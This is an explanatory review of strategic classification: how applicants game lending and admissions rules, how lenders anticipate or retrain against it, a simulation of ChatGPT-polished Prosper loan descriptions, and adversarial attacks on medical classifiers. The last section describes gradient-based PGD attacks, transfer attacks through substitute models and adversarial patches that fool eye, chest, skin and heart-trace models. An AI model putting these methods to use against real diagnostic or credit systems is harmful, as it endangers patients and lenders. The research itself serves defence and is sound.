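Declared income and tax-record income are both measures of what a borrower earns. Earning more helps the borrower repay, but writing a higher number on the form does not. The designer therefore has to assess the recorded value, and a list of inputs that only says "income" doesn't show whether the figure comes from the borrower or from tax records.

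Whether an input is cheap to change depends on the decision. Buying a new phone to get credit for furniture would make no sense, but a mortgage applicant might find it worth the money.

### Rewarding features that cause the outcome

A designer could prevent most gaming by using only features that nobody can change. A heart-attack score based on age alone would be very hard to game, but it would be inaccurate and would stay the same if a smoker quit. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) instead look for rules that make honest effort the best way to improve a score.

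Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework. Cheating is the better way to raise either mark alone. But if the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 1.5. If these rates stay the same however many hours a student spends, studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

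To match one hour of studying, a student would need 80 minutes of tricks, 40 spent cheating and 40 copying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, she would need only 48 minutes in all, and no choice of weights could make studying her best option. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that never penalises higher marks can make the desired effort worthwhile, a weighted sum can too.

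A mortgage rule can use the same idea. Paying off a credit card lowers both the applicant's credit utilisation and his debt-to-income ratio. A higher credit limit improves only his utilisation, and a forged payslip improves only his debt-to-income ratio. A rule that gives moderate weight to both measures therefore encourages paying off the card more than a rule that relies mostly on one. This works only while the tricks remain fairly hard. Payslips are now so easy to forge that adjusting the weights is no longer enough, and the lender has to check them.

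Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows how effort turns into features and that people keep trying to raise their scores, but a borrower usually only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who do just enough to be reasonably likely to pass, and who may misunderstand the rule or what causes what. For example, an applicant who has never heard of credit utilisation will not pay off a card to lower it.

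The designer also has to know which features cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues prove that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships among the features and the outcome. Correlations can easily mislead. For example, people with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, but drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent them. Medicine has trials to test such questions, but lenders rarely have experiments showing what happens to defaults when borrowers change a feature.

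*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (June 2026) avoids the difficulty by assuming that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features. This is roughly right for a patient who lowers her LDL cholesterol with a statin, but wrong for an applicant who overstates his income, because doing so doesn't make him as likely to repay as people who really earn that much.

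Miller and colleagues also give a formal version of the earlier credit-score example, in which a rule rewards only a by-product of the outcome. If working on the cause of the outcome makes the by-product easier to raise, people work on both and the outcome improves. The designer therefore needs to know how hard each input is to change as well as what causes the outcome.

### What a lender loses by using only causes

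In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) identify when a lender does best by using only the causes of repayment. In their example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on the borrower's social background, which the lender cannot see.

If everyone above some income repays, whatever their background, and all the borrowers whose repayment is uncertain can reach that income with acceptable effort, the lender can set a demanding threshold based on income alone. The uncertain borrowers then raise their incomes to meet it, and the rule makes no errors, even if people later become willing to make larger changes. A rule that also rewarded education would lead some applicants to spend their effort on a course that doesn't help them repay.

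Real borrowers at every income sometimes default, for example after an illness or a divorce. When Góis and colleagues allow for chance, their result is weaker. After people respond, the prediction error has an upper limit if the rule uses only causes, but not if it uses everything. That limit may be high, because the lender no longer uses education as a clue to the borrower's background.

In simulations, the most accurate rule gave the non-causal feature some weight when people could make only small changes, and none once they could make large ones. A lender should therefore consider keeping a feature that predicts repayment without causing it if the feature is hard to change. Most of the tests used synthetic data, and the theory assumes that the lender observes income directly, so it offers no protection against false income figures.

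Applicants may also disagree with the lender that the stricter rule is an improvement, because fewer of them get loans at first. Góis and colleagues find that applicants can still benefit in the long run if a default would hurt them badly enough and the rule leads enough of them to raise their incomes instead of gaming it.

### Credit scores from phones and email addresses

Research on digital footprints, the traces people leave by visiting a website, gives an idea of how much accuracy is at stake. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that sent out goods before customers paid. The shop recorded ten details that don't plausibly cause anyone to pay a bill, including the type of device, the email provider, the time of day, whether the customer's name appeared in the email address and whether the customer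 mistyped the address.

The digital footprint nevertheless predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score did. Berg and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random customer who pays above a random one who defaults. Guessing gives 50%. The bureau score reached 68.3%, the footprint 69.6% and the two together 73.6%, so a shop that used both would lose 5.3 percentage points by giving up the footprint. The shop already used a bureau score for larger purchases and for customers unknown to one of the bureaus. After it added the footprint, the default rate in this group fell from 3.62% to 2.33%, while the share of customers allowed to pay later rose from 39.0% to 40.1%.

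Bad borrowers may imitate the digital footprints of good ones. If imitation takes no money or effort, everybody will look the same and the footprint will predict nothing. The footprint could even become more informative if imitation takes enough money or effort that only good borrowers bother. Berg and colleagues argue that most of its predictive power comes from details that cost money to change, such as the device, or that require attention at every purchase, such as the time of day.

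The details that cost money to change were weaker predictors, with an AUC of 61.0% on their own against 67.2% for the rest. The protection therefore depends heavily on habits being hard to change, and software can change some of them at once. A mistyped email address was among the three most informative details, but a browser that fills in the address automatically prevents the mistake.

Berg and colleagues saw no sign of manipulation, but that is reassuring only for similar conditions. The average purchase was €318, and customers probably had little idea that their typing affected their credit. Mortgage applicants have far more to gain, and they often have a broker to advise them. A field experiment in Kenya has shown that it is possible to measure how much people would have to be paid to change their phone habits. The published version, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues,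 2020), presents the footprint as a complement to bureau scores. Using it that way would also limit the damage if people learned to imitate it.

Collecting more details of this kind can encourage imitation, as *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) shows in a theoretical model. When borrowers know that a lender relies on rich data, a good digital profile earns them a lower interest rate, so risky borrowers have more reason to fake one, for instance by applying from an iPhone. If faking is cheap and loans to risky borrowers lose money, the lender earns more by limiting the data it uses, even when additional data is free.

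### Loan descriptions rewritten by ChatGPT

A feature can also suddenly become much easier to fake for reasons unrelated to the lender. Prosper, a US website that matches borrowers with investors, once let borrowers explain in their own words why they needed a loan. A clear and careful explanation took time and some skill, and investors could learn from it. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2024, revised January 2026), Cong, Guo and colleagues simulated what would have happened if those borrowers had been able to use ChatGPT.

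The data covered 231,144 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008. Investors had funded 19,484 of them, and 35.3% of the funded loans had defaulted. GPT-4o mini, a small ChatGPT model, was told to rewrite the loan descriptions to improve clarity, make the reason for the loan compelling and make the borrower sound trustworthy. The rewritten descriptions were 18% longer on average and had 65% fewer language errors per word. On ten-point scales, people recruited online rated a sample of them 2.3 points higher for writing quality and 1.5 points higher for willingness to lend.

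Cong and colleagues next trained a model to act as the lender, using the descriptions and financial data such as credit grades and debt ratios. Repayment was known only for loans that investors had funded, so the researchers added a statistical correction for that selection. They tested the model on the original descriptions, then on the rewritten ones, before and after retraining it on similar text.

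| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 6.78% | 21.68% | 23.9% |
| Rewritten, lender unchanged | 15.09% | 18.94% | 14.5% |
| Rewritten, lender retrained | 12.19% | 19.87% | 20.6% |

A false positive is a loan that the model expected to be repaid but that ended in default. When the lender kept the same model, the false positive rate rose by 8.31 percentage points, and the return fell almost to the 14.4% earned by the best model that used no text. This was probably because ChatGPT made the descriptions more alike, so they were less useful for telling good borrowers from bad ones. Retraining the model recovered about two thirds of the lost return, which Cong and colleagues attribute to heavier reliance on financial data.

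The 14.4% figure comes from a different type of model, so comparing it with 23.9% may exaggerate how much the original text contributed. The fall from 23.9% to 14.5% does not have this problem, because only the descriptions changed.

Retraining helped only a lender that learned from repayments. Cong and colleagues built another version that copied the decisions of Prosper's actual investors. Its return was 6.2% on the original descriptions, 5.2% on the rewritten ones and 2.1% after retraining. These results conflict with their discussion, which describes such lenders as more or less recovering. A bank that retrains its model on its loan officers' past approvals could have the same problem.

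The simulation also let borrowers decide whether to use ChatGPT. Cong and colleagues set its cost to zero, and almost every borrower gained by using it, no matter how many others did. The only stable outcome was that everyone used it. Once lenders had adapted, borrowers' chances of getting a loan returned to about their earlier level, so most gained little overall. But anyone who stopped using ChatGPT would have been worse off.

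These results come from a simulation on loans from 2007 and 2008. No real lender received these applications, and Prosper no longer uses borrowers' descriptions. The rewriting was also fairly honest, since ChatGPT was told to present each borrower's story well but was not told to invent a better one. The percentages should not be applied to mortgages, which depend much more on financial records. The mechanism is probably general, though. Good writing never caused anyone to repay a loan, and it was useful to lenders only while it was hard to produce. A designer who keeps a feature because it is hard to fake should record the date of that judgement and check it again when new tools appear.

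### Rules that change the cost of gaming

A decision rule can make its own inputs easier to change, because it creates a market for the features it rewards. Kesari and Verstraete describe start-ups that sell "credit-builder" cards, which lend no money. The customer deposits cash and pays bills from it, and the company reports the activity to firms that calculate credit scores. Customers would have little reason to buy such a card if those scores didn't exist.

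*Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when every feature is for sale. If a rule awards three points for a unit of one feature and one point for a unit of another, an applicant who falls short will buy from whoever charges least per point, and a seller who charges more will get no customers. The first feature's price therefore settles at three times the second's, so a point costs the same whichever feature the applicant buys.

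A lender in such a market could not make gaming harder just by giving more weight to whichever feature looks expensive today, because sellers would adjust their prices. Raising the threshold would also have a limited effect, for the same reason. The rule would stay accurate only if the people who deserved approval also had more money to spend, which is troubling in a lending rule. The model assumes that sellers have no production costs and avoid a price war, and that buying a feature does not change the true outcome. It fits paid help with a credit score better than it fits laboratory results or tax records, which applicants ordinarily cannot buy.

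The best real example comes from university admissions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) cites reports that demand and prices for test preparation fell in the years after US colleges stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities instead. A college that had ranked its features by the old prices would have had to rank them again.

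Alhanouti and colleagues also simulated two rounds of admissions, using statistics on test scores and activities. A college that ignored how its first rule would affect the later cost of gaming made 25.9 wrong decisions per 100 applicants in the first round and 23.7 in the second. A college that planned for this effect made 26.8 in the first round but only 7.4 in the second, because gaming had become more expensive. The researchers chose the formula linking the first rule to later costs, so the size of the gain depends on their assumptions. A lender could gather its own evidence by tracking what credit-building services charge before and after it changes its rule.

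## Fitting a decision rule that expects people to respond

Even a lender that chooses its features carefully will keep some that applicants can change with money or effort, and it must decide how much weight to give each one. To choose weights that work well after applicants respond, the lender must estimate how much each applicant will change each feature, which depends on the weights themselves.

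### Who moves first

In strategic classification, the designer moves first by committing to a public rule. Each person then picks the features that maximize the value of the decision minus the manipulation cost. The designer foresees this and chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the changed features. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

In the version that Hardt and colleagues analyse, the decision is yes or no, and acceptance is worth the same to everyone. A person changes her features only if the change would get her accepted and acceptance is worth more than the trouble or expense of changing. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone who earns at least $50,000, and every applicant would overstate her income by up to $5,000 to get the loan. A threshold of $50,000 would approve people who earn as little as $45,000. A threshold of $55,000 would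 give the right decision in every case, because only people who earn $50,000 or more can reach it. But an applicant who earns $52,000 would have to lie to get the loan.

Other decisions, such as an interest rate or a credit limit, vary smoothly with the score. Everyone then has some reason to raise their score, and people's response is easier to calculate.

### How far each feature moves

Take a rule with one feature, x. The score is a + b × x, where b is the weight and a is the intercept, a fixed amount that the rule adds to every score. Suppose that each point of score is worth one unit of money to the applicant and that changing the feature from x to x′ costs him ½ × c × (x′ − x)². The square makes each further step more expensive than the last. One friend may be enough to pad a bank balance by $500 for a week, but $5,000 might take several. The applicant chooses x′ to maximise

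a + b × x′ − ½ × c × (x′ − x)²

One more unit of movement adds b to his score and costs him c × (x′ − x). He stops when the two are equal, which gives

x′ = x + b / c

The person changes the feature by its weight divided by its cost, c. The intercept doesn't affect his choice, because he receives it whatever he does. With several features, the same division applies to each one, unless changing one makes another easier or harder to change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) handles that case by replacing c with a table of costs for every pair of features.

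If everyone has the same cost, every applicant's feature rises by b / c and every score rises by b² / c. The designer can subtract b² / c from the intercept, which gives each applicant the score he would have had if nobody had gamed. The predictions are as accurate as before, but every applicant has wasted some effort.

Gaming makes a decision rule less accurate when applicants differ in how easily they can change a feature. An employee whose pay goes straight into tax records can do little to change his declared income, while a self-employed applicant may be able to raise it considerably. After both have responded to the rule, the same declared income could belong to an honest high earner or to a poorer applicant who inflated the figure, and no change to the intercept can separate them. A larger weight on income makes this worse because it gives the poorer applicant more reason to inflate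 it. The designer therefore usually lowers the weight on features that some people can change much more easily than others.

However, Björkegren and colleagues show that the best weight may be higher if the people who find gaming easy also tend to be better borrowers, because the change in their behavior then carries information. A lender should not assume this without evidence.

### An example with two kinds of applicant

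Suppose a lender wants to predict y, which equals an applicant's feature x before any gaming. This original x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half of the applicants have a manipulation cost of 1, so they move x by b. The other half cannot move it. Gaming does not change y. The lender measures error as the average squared difference between the score and y.

A lender who fits a rule to past data would get a naive one with b = 1 and no intercept. Its error is 0 if nobody games. Once people respond, half of the applicants have scores that are 1 too high, and the error is 0.5.

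The lender could subtract 0.5 from every score. The gamers' scores would then be 0.5 too high and everyone else's 0.5 too low, for an error of 0.25. To do better, it has to reduce the weight. With a weight of b, the gamers' scores rise by b², so the best intercept is −b² / 2 and the error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴ / 4

The first term is the error the lender adds by underusing an informative feature, and the second is the error that gaming still causes. Their total is smallest when b³ + 2b = 2, which gives a weight of about 0.77, an intercept of about −0.30 and a total error of about 0.14.

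This anticipating rule also has an error of 0.14 if nobody games. When people game, it overrates half of them by 0.30 on average and underrates the rest by the same amount. When they don't, it underrates everyone by 0.30. The error is the same in both cases because squaring counts overrating and underrating equally. The lender has replaced a rule whose error is either 0 or 0.5 with one whose error is always 0.14. Whether the new rule is better depends partly on how likely gaming is.

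### When the best rule is hard to compute

A designer can find the best rule by hand when there is one feature and two kinds of applicant, but even a computer may not be able to find it when there are many features and irregular costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard in general, so any method that did it quickly in every case would also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. This is true even if the designer knows the right answer for every person, and even if manipulation costs behave like ordinary distances.

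Finding the best rule is hard because accepting one combination of features also admits everyone who can easily change their features to match it, so the designer cannot judge combinations one at a time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a population of applicants, so that finding the best rule for them would also solve the puzzle.

The problem becomes easy when each set of features has a price and moving between two sets costs the difference. For example, going from 50 books at home to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The designer then only has to rank people by the price of their features and find the right cutoff. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes candidate cutoffs from the training cases, counts the mistakes each would make after people respond, and keeps the one with the fewest. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. It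 beat a standard classifier even when the gaming was slight and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

The hardness result is for the worst possible set of costs, so a particular lender may still be able to find a good rule. A lender can also make the search manageable by considering only weighted sums of a few features. The researchers in Kenya did this by trying every combination of up to three features.

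### Phone habits in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. The researchers built an app that collected data similar to what these lenders use, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid participants according to its prediction of a personal characteristic, such as income.

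In some weeks participants received a flat payment, and the app recorded their normal habits. In other weeks it offered a reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and some amounts were negative, so doing more of the behaviour reduced the payment. From the responses to these random rewards, the researchers could work out the manipulation cost, c, of each behaviour. If a reward of b changes a behaviour by b / c, dividing the reward by the change gives c.

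Text messages were the easiest behaviour to change. According to the estimates, a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls. Incoming calls were more than twice as hard to change as outgoing ones, presumably because someone else has to make them. Differences between people matter more for accuracy. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th.

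Björkegren and colleagues then fitted standard rules with LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops features that add little. They also fitted anticipating rules, using the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. The table gives the standard and anticipating rules for predicting income, with weights in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost of changing it | LASSO weight | Anticipating weight |
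|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Allowing for gaming cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters, but the weight on calls by only 13%.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers chose at random which rule each person faced and whether she could see it. Those who could see it received the formula in plain words and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The next table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics the app predicted.

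| | LASSO | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|
| On normal habits, without rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rules' error by 23%. The disclosed anticipating rules had 9.3% more error than the secret standard rules and 11% more than their own secret version. The sampling uncertainty is considerable, with 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 35% for the 23% figure and 1% to 18% for the 9.3% figure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight last revised the study in 2023. Their 2018 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the losses in performance at 17% and 6%.

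When the rules were public, those that anticipated people's responses had 11% lower error, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). For income alone, the gap was 5% and could easily have been chance. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than a simulation, because real people had money at stake and chose how to respond. But payouts averaged only $3 to $4 a week, less than a mortgage applicant stands to gain. Phone habits also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, making them weaker predictors than a lender's features.

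In the researchers' simulations, the simpler approach of dropping every feature that is easy to change sometimes made predictions worse, because such a feature can still provide useful information when given a lower weight.

Few lenders will run an experiment on this scale, but rough cost estimates can sometimes help. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change their behaviour for money. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). They implied that calls were 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, whereas the ratio in the experiment was about 14. The study's online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), tests rules built on these guesses. For income, the guesses reduced the predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with the measured costs,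 but they made no difference for intelligence.

### Retraining after people respond

Companies more often use a rule for a while, collect new data and refit. A lender that did this in the earlier example would start with a weight of 1. Refitting on the gamed data would reduce it to 0.8. People would then game less, so the next refit would raise the weight to 0.86, and after a few more rounds it would settle at about 0.85. The error would be 0.15, slightly worse than the anticipating rule's 0.14.

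*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for instance, may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after people responded to it. In the example, the stable weight is 0.85 and the optimal one is 0.77.

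The two differ because ordinary refitting treats people's current features as fixed, and so ignores that a lower weight would reduce gaming. As a result, routine retraining can undo an anticipating rule. If the lender launched the rule with a weight of 0.77 and then refitted it in the ordinary way, the weight would rise to 0.87. The error on the existing data would fall from 0.14 to 0.13, but once people responded to the new weight, it would rise to 0.16. A lender that adopts an anticipating rule therefore has to change its retraining procedure too.

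Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model's weights change by one unit, γ is how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values, and β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ / γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to about a thousandth of its original size or less. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

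The lender's example behaves this way if gaming becomes easy enough. Suppose the half who can game have a cost of 0.2, so they move x by five times the weight. Retraining then eventually alternates between weights of 0.8 and 0.2. While the weight is low, people game less and x looks reliable, so the lender raises the weight, and the gamers then change x much more. The error alternates between about 0.7 and 4.0. A rule that anticipates gaming would keep the error at 0.51, and giving everyone the same score would produce an error of 1.

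Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three features. The refitted rule always looked accurate on the data used to fit it, but even after 1,000 rounds its squared error in use still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400, compared with 7 for the anticipating rule. They chose the settings to show how bad the damage can get. The damage was milder in simulations based on the Kenyan data, where retraining came close to the anticipating rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

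Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation on the records of 18,357 borrowers, who could change three of ten features, including their credit utilisation and number of open credit lines. Repeated retraining converged within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but did not converge when they were easy to change. The features were equally hard to change for every simulated borrower, so the simulation left out the differences between people that cause most of the harm in lending.

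If people respond only weakly to a lender's model, a model that has stopped changing with retraining is close to optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues show. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably settles on the model with the highest possible error after people respond. A lender should therefore also compare its model's errors in use with those of a different rule, for instance by scoring a small random group of applicants with a lower weight on one feature.

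Thresholds cause a further problem because a tiny change in the model can change the outcome sharply. Suppose a clinic gives a preventive drug to everyone whose heart-attack score is at least 10%. The model puts a group of patients just above that level, their doctors treat them, and few of them have heart attacks. The refitted model rates the group as low-risk, so the doctors stop the drug and the heart attacks return. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal version of this loop in which the prediction flips between 0 and 1 forever.

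*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to medicine as a field where the condition for convergence fails for this reason. A single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute. The paper shows that there is always a stable mixture of models, from which the clinic picks one at random for each case. Its algorithm finds the mixture after trying relatively few models, which is valuable when each trial is slow, as with a score that predicts heart attacks over ten years. But a doctor would struggle to justify giving two identical patients different advice because of a random draw, and a stable mixture is not necessarily accurate.

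Keeping old data is a less drastic remedy. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can settle faster, and in more situations, than retraining on the latest round alone. For lenders with few new cases in each round, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) fit each new model to the worst data close to the sample in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*. They prove that retraining this way also settles, but under conditions similar to those of Perdomo and colleagues, so it does not solve the problem of thresholds.

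### Applicants who misjudge the rule

The game assumes that people understand the rule and respond to it perfectly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this with volunteers who had to improve a set of features under a known rule. The volunteers tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or more uneven weights.

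People who misread a rule may put effort into the wrong feature and fall short of the threshold, do more than they need to, or give up when they could have passed. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that these mistakes can hurt a lender as well as help it. If good borrowers tend to fall short while bad ones overshoot, the lender would be better off if all applicants were skilled at gaming.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, describe two ways a rule designed for perfectly rational people can fail. In over-defence, the designer guards against gaming that does not happen and turns away good applicants, such as the honest applicant who earns $52,000. In under-defence, people change their features more than the designer expected.

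| What applicants do | Error of naive rule | Error of anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0 | 0.14 |
| A quarter game | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Half game, as the designer expected | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Half game and move twice as far | 2.00 | 0.49 |

If applicants who game the rule move as far as the designer expected, the anticipating rule's error is the same however many of them there are. The naive rule's error equals the share of applicants who game, so the naive rule is better only when that share is below about one in seven. Misjudging how far people will move harms the anticipating rule more than misjudging how many will game, but the naive rule does even worse in that case.

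Lv and colleagues propose replacing the rational applicant with one who follows prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. Such a person feels losses more strongly than gains, judges results against a reference point and gives small chances too much weight. In tests on public credit data, a classifier designed for rational applicants was 76.1% accurate when the simulated applicants were rational and 69.5% when they were biased. The new classifier was 77.0% and 82.4% accurate, respectively. On public diabetes data, the older classifier's accuracy fell from 70.3% with rational responses to 64.7% with biased ones, while the new one's rose from 71.2% to 74.5%.

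The drop in the older classifier's accuracy is a fair warning, but the new one's advantage is less convincing. No real applicants took part, and the researchers simulated the biased ones using the same kind of theory that their classifier assumes. On the credit data, the new classifier also did one percentage point better than the older one with rational applicants, which is odd because the older one was designed for them. That difference could be noise. On a census dataset, the new classifier was more than three points behind in the same comparison.

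People in the Kenyan experiment did not behave exactly as the model assumes. When participants knew what the app was trying to guess but not how, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the wrong direction, compared with about a quarter when they could see the rule. Participants also responded less to penalties than to rewards. A simple reading of prospect theory would predict the opposite, but this may be partly because someone who makes few calls has little room to make fewer.

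Björkegren and colleagues' model, which assumes that people respond rationally, overestimated the harm from gaming. It forecast an error of $7.78 for the standard rules once participants could see them, but the actual error was $4.64. For the anticipating rules, it forecast $4.02 and the actual error was $4.13. The model therefore predicted that anticipating people's responses would reduce the error by $3.76, about seven times the actual reduction of $0.51. A lender that has only simulated its applicants' responses should expect a similar gap, and should try the new rule on a small random group before using it for everyone.

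## Small changes to scans, heart traces and application forms

Borrowers who game a lender's rule usually change a few features by noticeable amounts, while someone who wants to fool a mole classifier can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The defences differ too, because the designer of an image classifier can't drop the pixels or ask how hard each one would be to fake.

### Why tiny changes add up

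A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high gives a model 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1, and that the model simply multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. An adversary who wants a higher score raises every number with a positive weight by e and lowers every number with a negative weight by e. Each change then pushes the score up, and the total rise is

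e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where |w| is the size of a weight without its sign. If the average size is 0.001, the sum is about 150.5. With e at 0.01, which is two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, the score rises by about 1.5. The usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), gives 0.50 for a score of 0 and 0.82 for a score of 1.5. The model has gone from undecided to fairly confident that the mole is malignant, and the photograph looks the same.

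Random changes of the same size would do almost nothing, because most would cancel out. If every weight has the same size and each number moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.004, and the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.501. Coordinated changes of the same size would shift the score nearly 400 times as far.

A model's performance on blurred or noisy images is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle deliberate attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical image models on 40 kinds of image degradation, most of them specific to medicine. On questions about the images, scores fell by less than 20% for models built for medicine and by 54% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those results would help a hospital with poor cameras choose a model, but the ranking could be quite different under deliberate attack.

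Deep neural networks behave roughly like a weighted sum when their inputs change very slightly. Finlayson and colleagues report that researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour.

### How an adversary finds the right changes

In a weighted sum, the signs of the weights show which way to move each pixel. For a neural network, anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the numbers inside the model and reduce the error. An attack adjusts the pixels instead, to increase it. The simplest attacks take a single step. A stronger and very common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond a set limit.

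An adversary without a copy of the model has two main options. One is to submit many slightly different versions of an image and use the changes in the model's output to work out how to alter it, though the number of submissions could attract attention. The other is to train a substitute model for the same task, alter an image until it fools the substitute, and submit that image to the real system. The image often fools the real system too, probably because models trained on similar data rely on similar patterns. This method needs only one submission, so limiting the number of submissions would not stop it.

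### Eye, chest and skin images

Finlayson and colleagues tried both direct and transferred attacks in 2018. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, separately for three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, finding a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and telling malignant moles from benign ones. For the transferred attacks, they trained a second network of the same design, built the attacks against it, and then used them on the first.

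They also tested patches, visible patterns pasted over part of an image. A PGD attack must be calculated separately for each image, but one patch works on any image in almost any position. As a control, they used patches cut from the real images that the model had classified most confidently. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Images | Unaltered | PGD on the model itself | PGD transferred | Control patch | Adversarial patch transferred |
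|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 78.5 | 3.9 |
| Chest | 94.9 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 92.1 | 9.7 |
| Skin | 87.6 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 67.5 | 1.4 |

Even the skin model, which resisted transferred attacks best, did worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Under direct attack, all three models gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%, so trusting only high-confidence results would not have protected a doctor from the errors.

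These were the researchers' own models, not commercial products. The substitutes also had the same design as their targets, which helps attacks transfer more easily. But the researchers point out that many medical classifiers start from the same few public networks, so an adversary could often guess the design. They also suggest that someone could fix a patch to the camera lens. A check for later tampering would then find nothing, because the image file would accurately record what the camera saw.

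### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a line. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used 8,528 short recordings of the kind a smartwatch makes. A network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise, and was about 88% accurate.

Ordinary PGD left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce. The researchers therefore smoothed the changes by averaging each one with its neighbours. The network then misread 74% of the test traces it had previously read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. When asked which trace in a pair was altered, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary PGD and 50% for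 guessing.

Adding small random noise to an altered trace rarely undid the attack. Han and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of one altered trace, and the network got all of them wrong. Each trace that fools the network therefore seems to have many similar traces that also fool it, so a little noise picked up while the trace is sent to the clinic would probably not restore the right answer.

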